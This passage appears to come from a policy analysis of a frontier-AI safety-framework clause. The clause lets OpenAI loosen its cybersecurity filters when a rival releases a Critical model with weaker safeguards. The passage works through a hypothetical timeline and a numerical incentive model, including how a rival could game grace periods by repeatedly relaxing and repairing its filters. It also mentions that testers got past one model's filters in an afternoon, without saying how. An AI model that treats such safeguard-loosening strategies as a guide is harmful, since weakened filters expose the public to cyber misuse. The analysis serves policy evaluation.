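Suppose on 1 March a listed rival, G, releases a model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity. Testers get past its filters in an afternoon but need three weeks to get past OpenAI's. OpenAI spends ten days collecting evidence and refers the case to the outside body on 11 March. The body confirms the breach on 10 April, and OpenAI publishes the finding that day.

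If G repairs its filters by 24 April, OpenAI changes nothing. If G does not, OpenAI may loosen its own filters on hacking requests, down to its floor, until 23 July. It may not weaken its monitoring of users, its protection against theft or its safeguards against biological weapons. Under the present text, OpenAI could have loosened any of its cybersecurity safeguards without notice or an end date if it met the clause's other conditions.

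Grace periods need a limit because a developer could otherwise exploit them repeatedly. Without one, G could relax its filters at the start of every six-month period and repair them on day 53. It would get 6 for 29% of the period and 4 for the rest, an average of about 4.6 instead of 4, not counting any damage from publicity.

The clause protects the public better than it deters G. OpenAI can respond fast enough, after 54 days (a lag of 0.30), but if its floor allows only two thirds of a full response, G would lose at most 1.9. With a 76% chance that OpenAI and the outside body confirm the breach, G's expected loss is 1.4, less than the 2 it gains. To make up the difference, G would have to lose about another 0.75 from the published finding and any government action each time a breach is confirmed. A company that sells to banks and hospitals might well lose that much from a public finding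 that its filters failed in an afternoon, but one whose customers want a model without filters might use the finding to attract business.
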